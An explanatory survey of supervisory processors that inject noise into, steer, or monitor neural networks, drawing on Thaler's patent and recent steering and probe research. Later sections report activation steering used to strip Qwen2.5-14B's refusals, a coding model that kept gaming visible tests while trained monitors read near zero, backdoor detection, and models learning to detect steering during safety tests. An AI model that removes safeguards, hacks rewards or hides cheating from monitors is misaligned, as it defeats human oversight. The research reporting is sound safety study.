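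Their best method divided the 16 answers to each problem among four noisy copies of the model. The average score on six maths tests rose from 43.0% to 44.0% for one model and from 45.4% to 46.9% for another. These gains are small but took almost no extra computation. Using a single noisy copy for each training step scored slightly below ordinary training for one model and slightly above it for the other. Venkatkrishna and colleagues suggest that using a single copy makes the result depend too much on one random draw.

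All of these tests used noise during training, when a bad answer does little harm. Adding noise to a language model's activations during use can also weaken its trained safeguards.

### Using noise to examine a network

A supervisory processor can also use noise to learn about the watched network before deciding how to steer it. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) run the same image through a classifier up to 1,000 times, adding fresh random noise to the activations after each layer. They leave the weights unchanged and count how often the classifier chooses each class.

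With small amounts of noise, the counts show how stable an answer is. For a typical picture of a horse, the classifier kept answering "horse", but for an unusual one it soon began switching to "bird" or "airplane". Ren and colleagues define the escape noise of an image as the lowest noise level at which the original answer appears in no more than half of the runs. If an answer appears in 90% of runs at a noise level of 0.1, 65% at 0.2 and 45% at 0.3, its escape noise is between 0.2 and 0.3.

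Images with a low escape noise tended to be ones that, according to established measures, a network has to memorise individually. Those measures require training many networks, while escape noise requires only one. Escape noise also fell as the researchers gave more of the training images random labels, which forced the classifier to memorise them. The classifier became steadily more confident during training while its escape noise hardly changed, so escape noise was not just another measure of confidence.

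In one experiment, Ren and colleagues replaced all the images of one class with half the images of another, so that two labels referred to the same kind of picture. As they increased the noise in the activations, the classifier's answers moved from one label to the other. Noise in the image or the weights produced no such consistent shift. Adding noise to activations might therefore reveal more to a monitor looking for related patterns than adding it to weights, which is Thaler's method.

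When the noise is very large, the image no longer affects the network's answer. Each class's score is then the sum of a part that grows with the noise and a part that depends on the image but stays within fixed limits. Suppose that, for one draw of noise, the growing part is higher for "cat" than for any other class by at least 0.5 times the noise level, and that the image can raise or lower any score by at most 2. The image can then change the difference between two scores by at most 4, so above a noise level of 8 the answer is "cat" for every image. A different draw of noise may lead to a different answer, but the distribution of answers across draws depends only on the network.

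This distribution can reveal a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a classifier choose a particular class whenever an image contains a certain mark. An attacker can create one by adding a few altered images to the training data. Ren and colleagues found that under heavy noise, normal classifiers spread their answers over many classes, while those with a backdoor almost always chose the attacker's class. They saw this with five kinds of attack and three combinations of network and dataset. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, and its answers spread out again as the noise increased further. Large language models are also transformers, so the method may not work as well on them.

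The result is also a reason to be careful with Thaler's highest noise levels. Output that looks like random nonsense may reflect the network's own biases more than the problem it is working on. Ren and colleagues proved the result only for noise in activations, but in their experiments, adding enough noise to the weights also made the answers independent of the image.

### The comparison with the brain

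The thalamobot controls noise the way Thaler believes the thalamus controls the brain's chemical messengers. He models noise on adrenaline and noradrenaline, and learning on serotonin and dopamine.

Some brain chemicals act over wide areas, but neuroscientists don't regard the thalamus as their general trigger. Most of the noradrenaline in the cortex comes from the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem whose fibres reach much of the brain, including the thalamus. Dopamine comes mainly from cells in the midbrain, and serotonin from another group in the brainstem. The thalamus passes signals to the cortex and between cortical regions, mostly through faster and more specific connections.

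Noradrenaline also doesn't seem to work by changing connections at random. In an influential 2005 theory, Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen proposed that it changes the gain of neurons, or how strongly they respond to their inputs. If the gain of A and B in the small network doubled, their activations would rise from 1.0 and 0.5 to 2.0 and 1.0 every time, whereas random noise in the weights would produce different activations on each cycle.

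The theory supports part of Thaler's idea. In it, short bursts of activity in the locus coeruleus help an animal carry out its current task, while steady high activity makes the animal more easily distracted and more likely to try something else. Aston-Jones and Cohen suggested that frontal areas of the cortex judge whether the task is still worthwhile and use that judgment to influence the locus coeruleus. This resembles a critic that raises the noise when nothing good is happening, although the judgment comes from the cortex rather than the thalamus.

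Thaler's own account of the biology has also varied. In *A neurodynamic theory linking creativity and insanity*, published in Atlas of Science, he attributes the release of these chemicals to the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion and memory. He also gives dopamine as an example of a chemical that disturbs connections, whereas in the patent application he describes it as a reward chemical.

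## Steering by strengthening or weakening pathways

Noise can start a new chain or break up an old one, but it can't make a good chain last. The supervisory processor has to do that by changing the watched network's weights, either by speeding up learning while the chain is active or by altering particular connections. If it only needs to influence what the network does now, it can change the activations instead.

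### How Thaler strengthens a chain

Besides raising the learning rate for a promising chain, the thalamobot can raise a setting called momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next. If training adds 0.01 to a weight at every step and momentum is 0.9, the first change is 0.01, the second is 0.019, the third is about 0.027, and later changes approach 0.1. A chain that stays active therefore strengthens much faster than one that appears briefly. But nine-tenths of the last change carries over even after the chain breaks up, so the thalamobot would also have to reset the momentum then.

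Raising these settings across the whole generator speeds up learning in every module, including those in a bad chain that happens to be active elsewhere. Thaler also proposes a more selective method, which changes the link between two modules by an amount proportional to

(1/2 − δᵢ)(1/2 − δⱼ)

where δᵢ and δⱼ are the two modules' reconstruction errors at the same moment. The aim is to link modules that recognise the same pattern. The generator can then send each new pattern to the modules with the strongest links first, instead of broadcasting it to all of them.

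The rule goes wrong when neither module recognises the pattern, because the product of two negative numbers is positive:

| Error of one module | Error of the other | Change in the link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.16 |

Two modules that both fail badly end up with a stronger link than two that both succeed. The flaw is worse if the errors are straight-line distances, because these can exceed 1. Two errors of 2.0 would add 2.25 to the link, nine times as much as two perfect copies could.

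Smaller failures also add up, because most modules fail to recognise most patterns. Suppose two related modules both recognise the same one pattern in 1,000, with errors of 0.1 and 0.2, and have errors of 0.6 on all the others. The shared pattern adds 0.12 to their link and the 999 failures add 9.99, for a total of 10.11. Two unrelated modules that each recognise a different pattern would have a link of 9.91, so the generator could hardly distinguish the two pairs.

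Thaler offers the product only as an example of a suitable function, so a repair would fit his description. The simplest repair is to replace 1/2 − δ with zero whenever it is negative, which gives the related modules a link of 0.12 and the unrelated ones none. Links could then only grow, so they would also need to fade slowly. Another option is to keep Thaler's product but skip any pair in which both modules fail. The unrelated modules would then have a link of −0.07.

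Thaler also gives a more general rule, modelled on backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks:

Δw = η F(δᵢ) F′(δⱼ) F(δⱼ)

Here η is the learning rate, F is the chosen function of the error, and F′ is the rate at which F changes as the error rises. If F is 1/2 − δ, then F′ is −1, so the rule as printed would weaken the link between two modules that recognise the same pattern, and its sign would have to be reversed.

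With this choice of F, swapping the two errors gives the same result, so neither rule records which module came first. For example, a melody played backwards would strengthen the same links by the same amounts as one played forwards.

### How he breaks one

The thalamobot can break a bad chain by signalling one or more of its modules to train on an inverted pattern. A module that used to copy the byte 10110010 would learn to output 01001101 in response to it. The module's root-mean-square error for that byte would rise towards 1, so it would no longer join a chain when another module broadcast that byte. Thaler calls a module trained this way "naughto-associative".

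The other method is to make the modules forget by raising the noise while they train. Inversion is more precise because it targets a single pattern, but it could also damage the module's other memories, which depend on the same few middle units. The application gives no measurements for either method.

### A chip that rewrites its own connections

BrainScaleS-2, a chip developed at Heidelberg University, has a processor that can read a neural network's activity and use it to change the network's connections. The chip's artificial neurons are analogue circuits that communicate in brief pulses called spikes. A neuron sends a spike when incoming spikes push its voltage past a threshold. The circuits run about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons.

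*Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues, 2018) used a prototype chip with 32 neurons and 1,024 connections. Each connection had a sensor that measured how closely the receiving neuron's spikes followed the spikes arriving through that connection. A digital processor on the same chip could read these sensors, count each neuron's spikes and rewrite the weights.

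The task was a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to catch a moving ball. The playing field had 32 columns. When the ball was in a given column, the input for that column sent spikes to all 32 neurons, and the paddle moved towards the column of whichever neuron spiked most. The processor gave a reward of 1 for aiming at the ball's exact column, 0.7 for missing by one column, 0.4 for two, 0.1 for three, and nothing beyond that. It then changed every weight by

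Δw = β(R − R̄)e

where β is the learning rate, R is the reward, R̄ is the average recent reward for that column, and e is the reading from the connection's sensor.

Subtracting the average raises the standard as the network improves. If the average for a column is 0.4, missing by one column scores 0.3 above average, so the active connections get stronger. Once the average reaches 0.8, the same miss scores 0.1 below average and weakens them. The sensors also capture the order of events, which is not part of Thaler's product rule.

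After 50,000 rounds, which took about 25 seconds, the network aimed well enough to catch the ball in 93% of the columns. It needed the noise in its circuits to learn this. Small fluctuations let the same input make a different neuron win, so the network occasionally tried a new column and found a better reward. In a software simulation without noise, the network never did better than chance. When Wunderlich and colleagues added random currents to the simulated neurons, the simulated network learned faster than the chip and scored higher.

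Learning also compensated for manufacturing differences between the neurons. In one test without individual calibration of the neurons, a trained network could catch the ball in 85% of the columns. Shuffling the neurons reduced this to 47%, because the weights no longer suited their circuits, but another 50,000 rounds of learning raised it to 81%. The chip used 57 milliwatts and was at least ten times faster than the software simulation.

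This is a working example of reinforcement by a processor that reads internal activity, but the processor's judgment was easy because it also ran the game and always knew where the ball was. The processor didn't control the noise, which came from the circuits themselves.

*Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) describes a later experiment in which the processor rewarded neurons for responding to one of two spike patterns hidden in background noise. According to *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019), the processor can reconfigure all the other parts of the chip during an experiment, so it can change which neurons are connected as well as how strongly. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019) reports that a network with changing connections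 learned to tell types of iris flower apart.

*Verification and Design Methods* mentions work in which the processor also adjusted a network's distance from a critical point to suit the complexity of its task. At the critical point, each spike triggers one more on average. If each spike triggers only 0.9 others on average, a single outside spike starts a burst that averages ten spikes, including the first. At 0.99, the average burst is 100 spikes. A network close to the critical point therefore keeps traces of its input for longer, which can help with tasks that need memory but may interfere when each input should be processed independently. Like Thaler's noise setting, the distance from the critical point is a single quantity that governs the whole network.

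### Adding a vector to the activations

The usual method of activation steering begins with two sets of example texts, such as polite and rude ones. Researchers run both through the model, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector r, and they add a multiple of it to the activations x while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

where α sets the strength. In the small example network, suppose that units A and B average 2.0 and 0.5 on one set of examples and 1.0 and 1.5 on the other. The steering vector is then (1.0, −1.0). With α at 0.5, activations of 1.0 and 0.5 become 1.5 and 0, and the output falls from 1.0 to 0.75.

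Another version, directional ablation, removes the part of the activations along the vector. In this example, it would set both activations to 0.75, eliminating the difference between A and B.

Steering takes little computation and works immediately, but steering strongly at every token can damage the text. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, away from toxic language while it responded to ordinary instructions. Steering every token raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it, from 23.0 to 41.2. The answers also became more repetitive, and two AI judges rated them better than the unsteered answers less than half the time.

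### Steering only when a detector fires

One way to limit the damage is to steer only when a monitor detects a reason to. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes it, uses a condition vector to recognise a situation and a behaviour vector to change what the model does. CAST adds the behaviour vector if the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the condition vector exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with a condition vector of (2, 0) and a threshold of 0.8, activations of (1.0, 0.5) have a similarity of 0.89 and would trigger steering, while activations of (0.5, 1.0) have a similarity of 0.45 and would not.

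The detector can also choose the direction of steering. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) deals with models that judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of whether its logic is valid. A detector predicts from the activations whether the argument is valid, and steering pushes the activations one way for valid arguments and the other way for invalid ones. A version called K-CAST raised the accuracy of a Llama model with about three billion weights by up to 15 percentage points. But the detector's prediction is already an answer to the question, so much of the gain may come from passing that prediction to the output rather than from improving the model's reasoning.

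Other methods vary the strength continuously. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) scales the push by a trained probe's output. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares its method with a rule that pushes harder when a probe's score for the desired property is lower. The paper's own method, prefix steering, needs no detector. It applies a constant push to the last token of the input, and sometimes to the first few generated tokens, then stops.

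*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* criticises AlphaSteer, a rival method that learns a more flexible intervention, because its number of adjustable values grows with the square of the number of activations. A layer of 4,096 activations requires about 17 million values, compared with 4,096 for a single steering vector, so AlphaSteer can easily overfit when examples are scarce. *GAPS* (2026) points out that even methods that choose carefully when to steer usually change every activation at the chosen site. Its method also selects which neurons to steer at each step.

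### Letting a controller decide how much to steer

A threshold responds only to the current reading. Eshraghi and colleagues' controller, CLABS, also takes recent readings into account. At each token, it measures how far the activations fall short of a target along the steering direction, then sets the probability of steering that token:

p = p₀ + κₚe + κᵢē

In this formula, p₀ is a base rate, e is the current shortfall, ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, and the two κ values set how strongly the controller responds to each. Suppose p₀ is 0.3, κₚ is 0.2, κᵢ is 0.3, and each new reading contributes a fifth of the running average. When the shortfall first rises from 0 to 1, the probability of steering is 0.56. If the shortfall stays at 1 for five tokens, the probability reaches 0.70. The controller is therefore more likely to steer when a problem persists than during a brief dip.

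Feedback of this kind can overcorrect, so Eshraghi and colleagues worked out which settings are safe in a simplified model. In that model, a fraction φ of the current alignment with the target carries over to the next token, and steering a token adds g. One of their two conditions is that gκₚ must not exceed φ. If φ is 0.8 and g is 0.5, κₚ can be at most 1.6. A higher value could make the correction larger than the part of the error that carries over, so the alignment might swing past the target. The other condition limits κᵢ in a similar way. These conditions guarantee stability only in the simplified model, because a real language model responds to steering less regularly.

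The controller also doesn't eliminate the shortfall. With the settings above and a shortfall of 1 without steering, steering at the fixed base rate would leave an average shortfall of 0.25. Responding to the current reading reduces it to 0.17, and adding the running average reduces it to 0.11.

The table gives results from the test on ordinary instructions. The last column is the share of answers that GPT-5 mini, one of the judges, preferred to the unsteered version.

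| What was steered | Perplexity | Preferred to unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0 | – |
| Every token | 41.2 | 43.2% |
| A random half | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| The half furthest from the target | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| About half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |

Choosing the tokens carefully clearly helped, but the running average made little difference here. Its advantage was greater when only a small share of tokens could be steered. In separate tests that induced fear or sadness in the text, steering about half the tokens with CLABS had 89–92% of the effect of steering all of them. An automatic classifier measured the emotion in those tests. The perplexity figures come from a different task, so they don't show that one setting achieves both results.

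*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback between layers instead of between tokens. It treats the average difference between two sets of examples as an error and calculates each layer's steering vector from three terms: the error at that layer, the sum of the errors at earlier layers, and the change since the previous layer. If the errors at three successive layers are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, and the three terms have weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the steering at the third layer is 0.5 + 0.16 − 0.005, or about 0.66. The sum corrects errors that persist, and the change term reduces overshooting. The method calculates these terms from dataset averages when it builds the vectors, so it doesn't monitor individual conversations.

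They added it to an existing method, Mean-AcT, and tested the combination on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Model and method | Toxic outputs | MMLU score | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 4.17% | 53.1 | 13.98 |
| With Mean-AcT | 0.68% | 51.8 | 14.92 |
| With feedback added | 0.51% | 51.3 | 15.22 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 65.3 | 9.06 |
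| With Mean-AcT | 1.21% | 64.2 | 9.83 |
| With feedback added | 0.72% | 64.5 | 9.56 |

Most of the reduction came from steering itself. On Gemma, the extra benefit of feedback was smaller than the variation between runs, so it could be due to chance. Giving the sum too much weight could also worsen the results, especially when the current error had little weight.

The same method can remove a model's safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues used it to stop Qwen2.5-14B from refusing harmful requests, and the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a plain steering vector. Someone who takes control of a supervisory processor built to keep a model safe could therefore use it to make the model unsafe.

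For a robot, the feedback can come from its surroundings. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Earlier work held selected neurons at a constant value, which often made the robot worse at its task because the value didn't adapt as the situation changed. The newer method measures the gap between the current value and a target, such as twice the initial height, and uses it to adjust each chosen neuron as the robot moves.

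### Changing activations until a probe gives the desired reading

A probe can also provide the direction in which to change the activations. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) keeps the probe's weights fixed and changes the activations in small steps until the probe's output indicates the desired property.

The earlier probe, with weights of 2 for A and −3 for B, gives activations of 1.0 and 0.5 a probability of 0.62. Each step to raise this probability changes the activations in proportion to the probe's weights and to the difference between the probability and 1, which is 0.38 here. With a step size of 0.1, one step raises A to about 1.08, lowers B to about 0.39, and raises the probability to 0.73. The network then continues from the altered activations, and its output falls from 1.0 to about 0.92.

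Tucker and colleagues applied this to an image classifier with about 51% accuracy. They gave it the correct category for each image, animal or vehicle, by adjusting its activations until a probe classified the image correctly. Accuracy rose to about 53%, or 54% with an improved probe. This is a small gain for information that rules out about half the possible answers, so the classifier evidently made limited use of the added information.

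One possible reason is that a network can store the same property in more than one place. If two units both indicate "animal" but the probe reads only one, changing that unit may not affect the answer. The improved probe used dropout, which hides a random share of the activations during training so that the probe has to learn from all the useful ones.

In another experiment, simulated cars had to cross a junction without colliding. When the researchers hid all nearby cars from one car, only 86% of trials ended without a crash. Correcting that car's activations to show that another car was near helped prevent collisions, but dropout made no significant difference this time. In both experiments, the correct information came from outside the network. A supervisory processor would need an equally reliable source, because a wrong instruction would steer the network as effectively as a correct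 one.

### Using a probe as a reward

A probe's score can also guide training, producing lasting changes in the weights. Of the methods tested on language models, this is the closest to Thaler's reward detector.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used it to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. They worked with Gemma 3 12B, and the process had four steps:

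1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. The model reconsiders each suspicious claim and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The original model also judges whether they are clear and relevant.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with high scores more likely.

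Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, labelled the examples used to train the probes. Scoring every response during the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims. Another 13 came from fixing or retracting claims, and 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. These figures depended on generating 32 possible corrections for each claim and using the probes to choose among them. Most of the benefit therefore required the monitor to keep running after training.

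The monitor caught 56% of the hallucinations, and the model failed to fix or retract 42% of those. Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final results, so the measured improvement partly reflects agreement with Gemini, although the researchers checked many of its judgments by hand.

Side effects were small. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, but most other test scores changed by less than one point.

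Prasad and colleagues generated 256 possible corrections for each false claim. Choosing among them with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than asking Gemma to score them. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about a correction's quality that its written scores didn't reliably capture. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other attempts to draw rewards from a model's internal states, including one that uses them to choose the best of several answers.

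A model trained on a probe's score may learn to raise that score without improving its behaviour. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the responses of the model in training. The model in training could therefore influence the score only through the text it wrote, not by changing its own activations. After training, the probes chose corrections equally well from either model's activations, which suggests that 360 steps of training had not taught the model to mislead them. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might do so.

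## Ways the feedback between monitor and network goes wrong

When a monitor's readings control noise, learning or steering, its mistakes change the network activity it reads next, which makes some errors grow and hides others. A monitor that only records activity can be wrong without affecting the network.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Suppose the best noise level for a generator is 0.08, and the supervisory processor corrects the level at every step by k times the error it observes. If the readings are current, each new error is the old one multiplied by 1 − k. With k at 0.8, an error of 0.04 falls to 0.008 and then to 0.0016. With k at 1.5, the correction overshoots, but the new error is only half the size of the old one. With k above 2, each overshoot is larger than the previous error, so the noise level swings further from the target at every step.

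Delay lowers this limit because the processor keeps correcting an error it has already fixed. In the table, k is 0.8 throughout, and the error stays at 1 for some time before corrections begin.

| Delay | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One step | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.28 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Two steps | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.40 | −1.56 | 0.04 | 2.15 |

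With one step of delay, the error swings back and forth but gradually dies away, while with two steps the swings grow. Noise that started at 0.12 would then fall to about 0.02 by step 4 and rise to about 0.17 by step 8. Under the invented noise levels used earlier, the generator would go from nonsense to plain memories and then to worse nonsense.

The rule behind the table is

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k eₜ₋d

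where eₜ is the error at step t and d is the delay in steps. To find the limit for a delay of one step, suppose that the error changes by the same factor z at every step. The rule then becomes z² = z − k. When k is above 1/4, the solutions are complex numbers, which means that the error oscillates, and the size of its swings changes by a factor of √k per step. The swings therefore shrink only if k is below 1. The same method gives a limit of about 0.62 for two steps of delay and 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)) in general. For ten steps, the limit is about 0.15.

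If a camera's readings arrived 33 noise cycles late and the thalamobot corrected the noise on every cycle, k would have to stay below about 0.05. If the thalamobot instead waited to see the full effect of each correction before making the next, the limit on k would return to 2, but corrections would be far less frequent.

Delay matters less in a system that settles by itself. If 20% of any error fades at each step without correction, the system is stable for every k below 0.2, however long the delay. *Asymptotic amplitudes and cauchy gains* finds a similar limit in a model of inhibitory biological feedback. With a constant input, the model was stable at any delay when the feedback strength was below 3.9, and it began to oscillate at about 5.1 even with no delay. These values depend on the model's units, so they can't be applied to a noisy generator.

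The calculation also assumes that the processor knows the target noise level, but Thaler doesn't say which level is best. *Improved control of delayed measured systems* analyses a method that needs no target because it responds to the change between successive readings. With current readings, this method can stabilise a system whose deviation changes sign and grows by a factor of up to 3 at each step. Adding one step of delay to the same equations reduces the maximum factor to about 1.67. The method can't stabilise a deviation that keeps growing in one direction.

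Stored errors can cause overshooting too. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this in an untrained model with 150 layers. Steering in proportion to the current error left some of the error uncorrected. Adding a second term, the sum of earlier errors, removed the rest but first pushed the model well past the target. A third term, which responded to the rate of change, reduced this overshoot. Thaler's timer can overshoot in the same way, leaving the noise too high for a good chain to survive when one finally forms.

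### Alarms that are mostly false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad chains and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and that one chain in 10,000 is bad. Among a million chains, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or fewer than one in 100.

If people review the alarms, false alarms waste their time. If each alarm automatically raises the noise, healthy chains set off 99% of the noise bursts. Each burst can also break other chains, and the damage can last if the modules are learning. A good chain that forms 100 times has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, assuming that the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a filter that misclassifies a chain once is likely to do so again, so the same healthy chains would be disrupted repeatedly.

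Automatic learning has the opposite effect. If good ideas are also one in 10,000 and a reward detector has the same error rates, it strengthens 9,999 worthless chains along with 95 good ones. The worthless chains then recur more often, so the detector has more chances to strengthen them further.

Alarms can also cause further alarms. Noise produces unfamiliar patterns, an anomaly filter flags them, and the processor raises the noise again. As with bursts of spikes near a critical point, the sequence gets longer as the average number of alarms each alarm triggers approaches 1, and above 1 it may never end. Ignoring alarms for a short time after each burst of noise can break the cycle, but the monitor then misses any real fault during that time.

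The usual remedy is a second check before any lasting action. The table assumes that all checks have the same error rates and make independent errors.

| Checks that a chain must fail | Bad chains flagged | Good chains flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

Two filters that read the same activations tend to make the same mistakes, so real checks would improve less than this. Later filters help more if they use different evidence. In OpenAI's monitoring, for example, an AI reviewer reads the conversations that the probes flag. A thalamobot could pause learning after the first alarm and raise the noise only after the second, since a pause does little harm if the alarm is false.

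### Faults that become normal

Thaler's anomaly filter keeps learning, so any pattern that repeats eventually stops registering as an anomaly, even if a fault is causing it. Suppose a group of modules fails and keeps producing the same wrong pattern. The filter's reconstruction error for this pattern starts at 0.60, the alarm threshold is 0.30, and each frame reduces the error by 5%. The alarm stops after 14 frames, which is less than half a second of video. Slower learning only delays this. At 0.01% per frame, the alarm would stop after about four minutes.

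Thaler wants the filter to work this way, which is useful in a search for ideas, but a monitor that also has to keep the network healthy needs a reference that doesn't adapt. Engineers could train a second filter while they know the network is working properly and then freeze its weights. The two filters together would distinguish cases that neither can distinguish alone:

| Adaptive filter | Frozen filter | Likely meaning |
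|---|---|---|
| Low error | Low error | Familiar, healthy activity |
| High error | High error | Something new |
| Low error | High error | A change that has become routine |
| High error | Low error | An old pattern that has returned after a long absence |

Persistent faults belong in the third row, along with every idea the generator has successfully learned. As learning continues, the frozen filter flags more legitimate activity, and someone eventually has to retrain it. Whoever does so should test the network's behaviour first, because otherwise the new reference may include the fault.

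### Critics that noise blinds

In Thaler's cycle of noisy and quiet periods, the noise reaches the thalamobot as well as the generator. As a simple illustration, suppose a critic scores good chains at 0.7 and bad ones at 0.3, approves anything above 0.5, and sees one good chain in every 100. If noise adds a random error to each score with a standard deviation of 0.1, the critic still approves 98% of good chains and only 2.3% of bad ones, so about 30% of the chains it approves are good. If the standard deviation rises to 0.4, it approves 69% of good chains and 31% of bad ones, and only 2.2% of the chains it approves are good, compared with 1% if it chose at random.

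Noise might instead stop the critic from recognising anything. This is worse in one respect, because the thalamobot raises the noise whenever the critic recognises nothing good, which impairs the critic further. The system can then get stuck at its noisiest setting while good chains pass unrecognised.

A maximum noise level would limit the damage, and scheduled quiet periods would let the critic recover. The modules should stop learning during the noisy periods so that they don't store chains that a working critic hasn't scored. Separate hardware can protect a critic from the noise. A critic inside the generator could instead score each chain 16 times with independent noise and average the results. This would reduce the standard deviation of the score from 0.4 to 0.1 but take 16 times as much computation.

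### Critics that confirm their own choices

A critic that learns from patterns it has already reinforced can become confident without new evidence. Suppose two patterns are equally good, and the generator chooses between them by drawing a ticket at random, starting with one ticket for each. Whenever a pattern appears, the critic approves it, and this reinforcement adds another ticket for that pattern. The pattern that appears first then has a two-thirds chance of appearing next, and if it does, its chance rises to three-quarters.

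The probability that one chain takes all of the first ten draws is 18%, compared with 0.2% without reinforcement. A critic that counts appearances would rate the winning chain much higher, although its only advantage is the critic's earlier reinforcement.

This could happen in several places in Thaler's design. The thalamobot's associative memory may train continuously on chains while helping to complete them, and the thalamobot may adjust its interpretation of the display while the modules deepen their memories. Thaler writes that the system will "invent significance, valid or not" for its own activity. He offers this as part of a theory of artificial consciousness, but it would be a defect in a tool for finding useful ideas.

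The critic therefore needs some evidence that it didn't create. The 2008 patent's device carries out a plan and measures the effect, which provides such evidence if the measurement is sound. The system could also try some chains that the critic rejected and leave some approved chains unreinforced, because otherwise the critic has no data on what would have happened if it had decided differently.

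### When a reading of zero proves nothing

A network trained against a monitor can learn to avoid detection. A low monitor score after training may therefore mean that the network's behaviour has improved, or only that the monitor no longer detects the problem.

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write short Python programs. Each problem had one visible test, which determined the reward, and two hidden tests. The model could solve the problem properly or cheat, usually by writing a program that just returned the answer to the visible test.

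Three monitors were used to penalise cheating during training. One was a linear probe on the model's activations. The other two cut the model's written reasoning short and had a frozen copy of the model answer from that point. If the copy already gave the model's final answer, the monitor flagged this as suspicious, because the cheating answer was available from the start. One of these two monitors cut the reasoning at five points, and the other cut it only once, a quarter of the way through.

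All three monitors had passed a test on 256 answers from an earlier training run, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78. A fourth monitor, a language model that read the reasoning and the program, scored 0.505, which is no better than guessing, so Zhou and Tao didn't use it in training.

The model was trained three times with each monitor, and only the random seed changed between those runs. After 120 training steps, the hidden tests were run on 128 answers from each version. An answer counted as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

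| Monitor used in training | Typical score at the end | Cheating in each run |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | – | 98% |
| Probe | Almost 0 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Five cutting points | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| One cutting point | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

The scores in the last two rows are medians. With either of these monitors, the median could be zero whether the network cheated rarely or almost always. The averages didn't reveal the cheating either. With one cutting point, the run with 93% cheating had an average score of 0.02, while the two better runs had averages of 0.13 and 0.15. The runs did behave differently, though. In the three with less cheating, 31–42% of answers passed every test, compared with at most 3% in the others.

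The probe failed because Zhou and Tao had tested it on activations at the end of the program, but during training it read a later position, after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully. From the first recorded step onward, its score there was about one billionth, and it never gave a useful signal. These runs were therefore close to training without a monitor, and they don't show whether a working probe would have prevented cheating.

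Three runs per monitor show that the same reading can accompany very different behaviour, but they are too few to tell how often this happens or which monitor is better. The runs also used training settings in which cheating is common. The penalty compared each answer only with other answers to the same problem, which made a score near zero easy to reach. Zhou and Tao don't describe even the better runs as controlled, because the model still cheated and might have cheated more with further training. They conclude that a monitor used in training needs a separate test of behaviour.

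### When the network can detect the steering

Researchers sometimes steer a model in safety tests to see how it would behave under other conditions. The results are hard to interpret if the model can detect the steering and respond to being steered instead. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) investigated whether models can learn to detect steering.

Researchers fine-tuned seven models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. In half of the steering examples, the model had to name the concept. The rest included prompts that suggested a different concept, random vectors of the same length, and runs with no added vector. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

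After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. Before training, none of the seven models detected more than about 8%. In the main test, no trained model reported steering when there was none. But Gemma 2 9B, when trained and tested with vectors added a quarter of the way through its layers, reported steering every time, even when no vector had been added.

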